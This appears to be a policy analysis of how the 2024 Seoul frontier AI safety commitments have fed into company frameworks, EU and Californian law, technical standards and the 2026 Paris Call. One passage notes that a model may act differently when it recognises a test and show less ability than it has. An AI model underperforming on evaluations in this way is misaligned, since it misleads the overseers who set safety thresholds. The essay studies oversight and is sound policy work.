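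Companies have different incentives when they set a shared safety limit, because it affects their models differently. Suppose three developers have to agree on how well a model may perform on a cyberattack test before they must delay its release. Their best unreleased models score 40%, 45% and 55%. A limit of 50% would delay only the third company's model, and 60% would delay none. All three might accept 60%, even if independent experts thought 35% was the highest safe score. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that developers should contribute expertise but that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules.

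Companies have a reason to want common limits, because a developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to one that does not. An agreement can protect the more cautious developer. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this case, arguing that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom". But an agreement helps only if somebody checks that the limits are strict enough and that companies follow them.

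The day before the Évian lunch, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join a committee project on the same risks. The project will almost certainly take longer than a text negotiated by three companies, but people outside those companies can help write the result.

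## How far company promises have become standards for frontier models

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before they refused to release it. The promise is specific enough to trace from the summit into company policy, law and standards. It has since appeared in a European code of practice and a Californian law, but apparently not in any published standard from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC or ETSI.

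### What the companies promised at Seoul

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, to explain how it chose those thresholds, and to give examples of them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that its safeguards brought the remaining risk below it. If no safeguards could do this, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

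The companies had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, showing how they had done this. They kept a lot of freedom, because each would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Each could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. The text mentions international standards once, in a promise to contribute to them and take them into account. It does not appoint anyone to check the results.

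The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The list was unusually broad, with companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States, but the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

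There was already some reason for doubt. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report about a promise made at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. According to that report, three of the four developers involved had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access.

A threshold is useful only if it triggers an action. For example, a company might decide that a model is dangerous once it solves 60% of a set of difficult virology problems, and then release it only if the company's filters block at least 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An outsider can check both numbers to see whether the company kept its word, but cannot do the same if the company promises only to "consider additional safeguards" when risks become "severe".

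### Who kept the promise

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025. According to ITU's summary, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta and xAI were among those that had not fully met them. The Midas Project also graded quality, and even the companies that had met the commitments did poorly. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

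So "met" meant roughly that a company had published something on each point it had promised to cover, whether or not the thresholds would work.

Little changed over the rest of the year. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

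The most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that also takes part in JTC 21. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks:

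| Area | Median company | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who can object, who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which dangers to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The thresholds belong to the last of the four areas, where even the combined best practice is weak. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. The companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

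These scores call for some caution. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the companies are young compared with airlines. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a careful company may score badly if it publishes little, and a company may score well even if it ignores its own framework. They also checked whether each promise was present without judging its quality. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch ranked the companies differently, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas in this assessment Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%.

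*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses a different set of promises, which sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Its results suggest that the largest developers are better at meeting such commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. In SaferAI's scores, the same six companies average 24% and the other six 14%. The Forum's guidance on writing frameworks may have helped its members, but they also have far more money and staff.

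### Promises that weakened

A company can weaken a threshold once its model has crossed it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the specific limits on cyber capabilities in the company's draft framework, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. xAI had also promised to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

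Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it must say publicly that it has done so. If every company had such a rule, a single release could lead them all to relax their requirements. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that these companies could all weaken their standards together.

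Anthropic, which had the best score in both assessments, released a new version of its framework in February 2026 that dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. SaferAI's scores are for the previous version. A serious argument for the change is that if one cautious developer stops and the others carry on, the least cautious companies end up with the most capable models. But in the Seoul text, the companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control, with no exception for what their competitors did.

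A company may revise its framework to fix a mistake, such as a test that measured the wrong thing, rather than to weaken its commitments. Most of the frameworks came without a list of changes and reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell which kind of revision a company had made. The companies had promised at Seoul to give those reasons.

### From promise to law

Two laws now refer to company frameworks. One is the EU AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance through a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has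 not yet reached. It must explain which tiers it considers acceptable and what it will do if a model goes beyond them. The company still chooses the tiers, but the AI Office can question its choice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they take account of national and international standards. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, but leaves each company to work out which test result would indicate such a risk.

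The G7's reporting framework comes from the code of conduct its members agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Companies that choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Hiroshima reporting framework |
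|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that signed | Companies that signed; others covered by the AI Act must show compliance another way | Developers with over $500 million in revenue whose models used more than 10²⁶ training operations | Companies that volunteer |
| Dangerous capability levels | "Set out thresholds" for intolerable risk | Measurable risk tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds | Describe how it identifies and evaluates risks |
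| What is disclosed | A public framework; sensitive details to governments | Full framework to the AI Office; a public summary where needed | A public framework, with reasons for major changes | Public answers to a questionnaire |
| Who checks | Nobody appointed | The AI Office | California's attorney general | Readers of the answers |
| On breach | Bad publicity | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Bad publicity |

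The European version is the strongest. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026 and can restrict a model as well as fine its developer. The duties behind the code are mandatory, even for developers that choose not to sign it.

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise very little, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company writes that it "may delay" a risky release, a prosecutor will find it hard to show that releasing the model broke the promise. But a company that makes a major change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under that rule, xAI would have had to explain publicly why it dropped its limits.

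Both laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer with a more efficient training method may build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, which gives the EU more scope to cover such models.

### What formal standards contain

A few existing standards come close to the Seoul requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, so a frontier developer could focus on late deliveries and customer complaints, as long as it also assessed the effects on people. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk but contains no requirements. ETSI's security standard mainly covers attacks on a model rather than attacks the model could help someone carry out.

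An older document, ISO/IEC Guide 51, may be a better starting point. It guides committees in writing safety standards for any product, and it defines risk in terms of harm, as the AI Act does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and from ISO/IEC 23894, but gives priority to Guide 51 on content because that guide is about protecting people.

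Europe has hardly begun work on a standard for general-purpose models. The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists, but the Commission has not requested one, and JTC 21 is still working on the overdue standards for high-risk systems. Internationally, SC 42 is drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI. The committee project that ANSI advertised in June 2026 is more relevant because it deals specifically with managing frontier risks. On the normal timetable, a standard proposed that summer would reach its final vote in 2029.

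### What holds standards back

The main obstacle is that nobody has settled where the thresholds should be. Governments planned to propose some before the Paris summit but never did. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the assessment of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues, concludes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough.

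Even a committee that agreed on the danger would find it difficult to measure. A trial might test whether a model helps beginners with a laboratory technique that could be misused. If three of 20 people succeeded with ordinary internet access, and six of another 20 succeeded with internet access and the model, the success rate would have doubled. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 23% of the time. A trial with 400 people and the same success rates would be convincing, but it would cost far more and might take longer than the time between two model releases. The committee would still have to decide whether an increase from 15% to 30% was intolerable.

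The International AI Safety Report found that a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This is a bigger problem for thresholds than for most requirements, because a model that shows less ability in a test than it has looks safer than it is.

A test result can also become outdated when better tools, or extra training on a narrow task, make an existing model more capable. For this reason, Microsoft has promised to retest its models at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed scored 10% or less on accounting for such improvements. A standard would need to specify when a result stops being valid, and it is hard to choose an interval that suits both a chatbot and an agent whose tools change every week.

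Writing a standard also requires knowing how unreleased models perform on dangerous tasks, and the people who have seen this mostly work for the developers. The AI safety institutes have some of this knowledge, but they depend on the companies' consent and may not be free to share what they learn with a committee. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders examine or contribute to its test methods, and none had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. A committee member from a university or consumer group could therefore argue about whether a threshold was clear, but would struggle to show that it was too high.

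### Standardise the process now, or wait?

A committee could leave the numbers open and standardise the process. Each developer would have to:

- set its thresholds before it tests the model
- explain how it chose them and who can approve an exception
- state what it will do at each threshold, in words that commit it to act
- publish every later change with the reasons.

A company could still choose a high limit, but this would make the choice visible and prevent the company from quietly moving the limit after seeing the results. SaferAI's scores support starting here, because the combined best practice scores 75% on governance, so most of what a committee would need already exists in one company's framework or another. For example, NVIDIA runs safety drills, G42 has a dedicated risk committee and annual external audits, and Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously.

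In a report, the World Internet Conference also supports setting thresholds in advance. For risks whose effects would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment and ways for people to take over, limit or shut down a system. Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, so the idea has some backing in China, where few developers have published a framework. Two contributors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also worked on SaferAI's assessment, so the two reports are not fully independent.

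Some people would go further and set thresholds immediately. *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes interim limits based on expert judgement. A model would count as especially risky if it could help make biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code, or if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Experts would later replace these descriptions with measurable benchmarks where they could. CFG points out that radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. The comparison is only partly fair, because radiologists could study people who had been exposed to radiation, and there is no similar record of harm from a model that copied itself.

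The case for waiting is that a standard written now would probably describe what companies already do, and the median company scores 18%. Committees work by consensus, so the developers with the weakest frameworks could resist anything much stronger. Once the text existed, a company could follow it and tell customers, courts and regulators that it had met the international standard. In Europe, a harmonised standard would also carry a presumption of conformity, so a weak one could replace a stricter code of practice. The standard might take years to revise, and meanwhile companies experimenting with better tests might settle for the ones it contains.

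This is a good argument against standardising the limits, because practice there is poor and still changing, but a weaker one against standardising the process. A rule that companies must explain changes to their thresholds is unlikely to become harmful when better tests are developed. The danger is greatest if lawmakers treat a process standard as proof that a model is safe. They could avoid this by giving the standard legal effect only for the duties on governance and disclosure, as the Commission can when it cites part of a standard.

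### The Paris Call

The latest attempt to move from promises to standards came on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, separate from the summit series, with about 50 people taking part by video. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, lists the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process and the G7's Évian meeting among the efforts it builds on.

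The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), and four civil society and research bodies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version does not.

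The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so readers can compare them. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

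The Paris Call is more practical than the Seoul text on shutdown, but it omits the requirement to set thresholds. Signatories must be able to stop a model, but they don't have to decide in advance when they would. The Seoul commitments still apply to the 20 companies that made them, but only five of those companies signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The missing deadline is a step backwards. The Midas Project could grade companies in February 2025 because they had agreed to publish by then, but nobody will be able to grade the Paris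 Call's signatories in this way. Mistral AI is an example of why this matters, since it signed the new declaration after missing the Seoul deadline and still had no published framework ten months later.

In the declaration's strongest sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. For now this commitment requires little, because there are hardly any standards for those authorities to recognise outside the EU. To change that, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the other European signatories could propose a project in SC 42 and supply enough experts for it, but to win the vote they would have to persuade many countries that did not sign.
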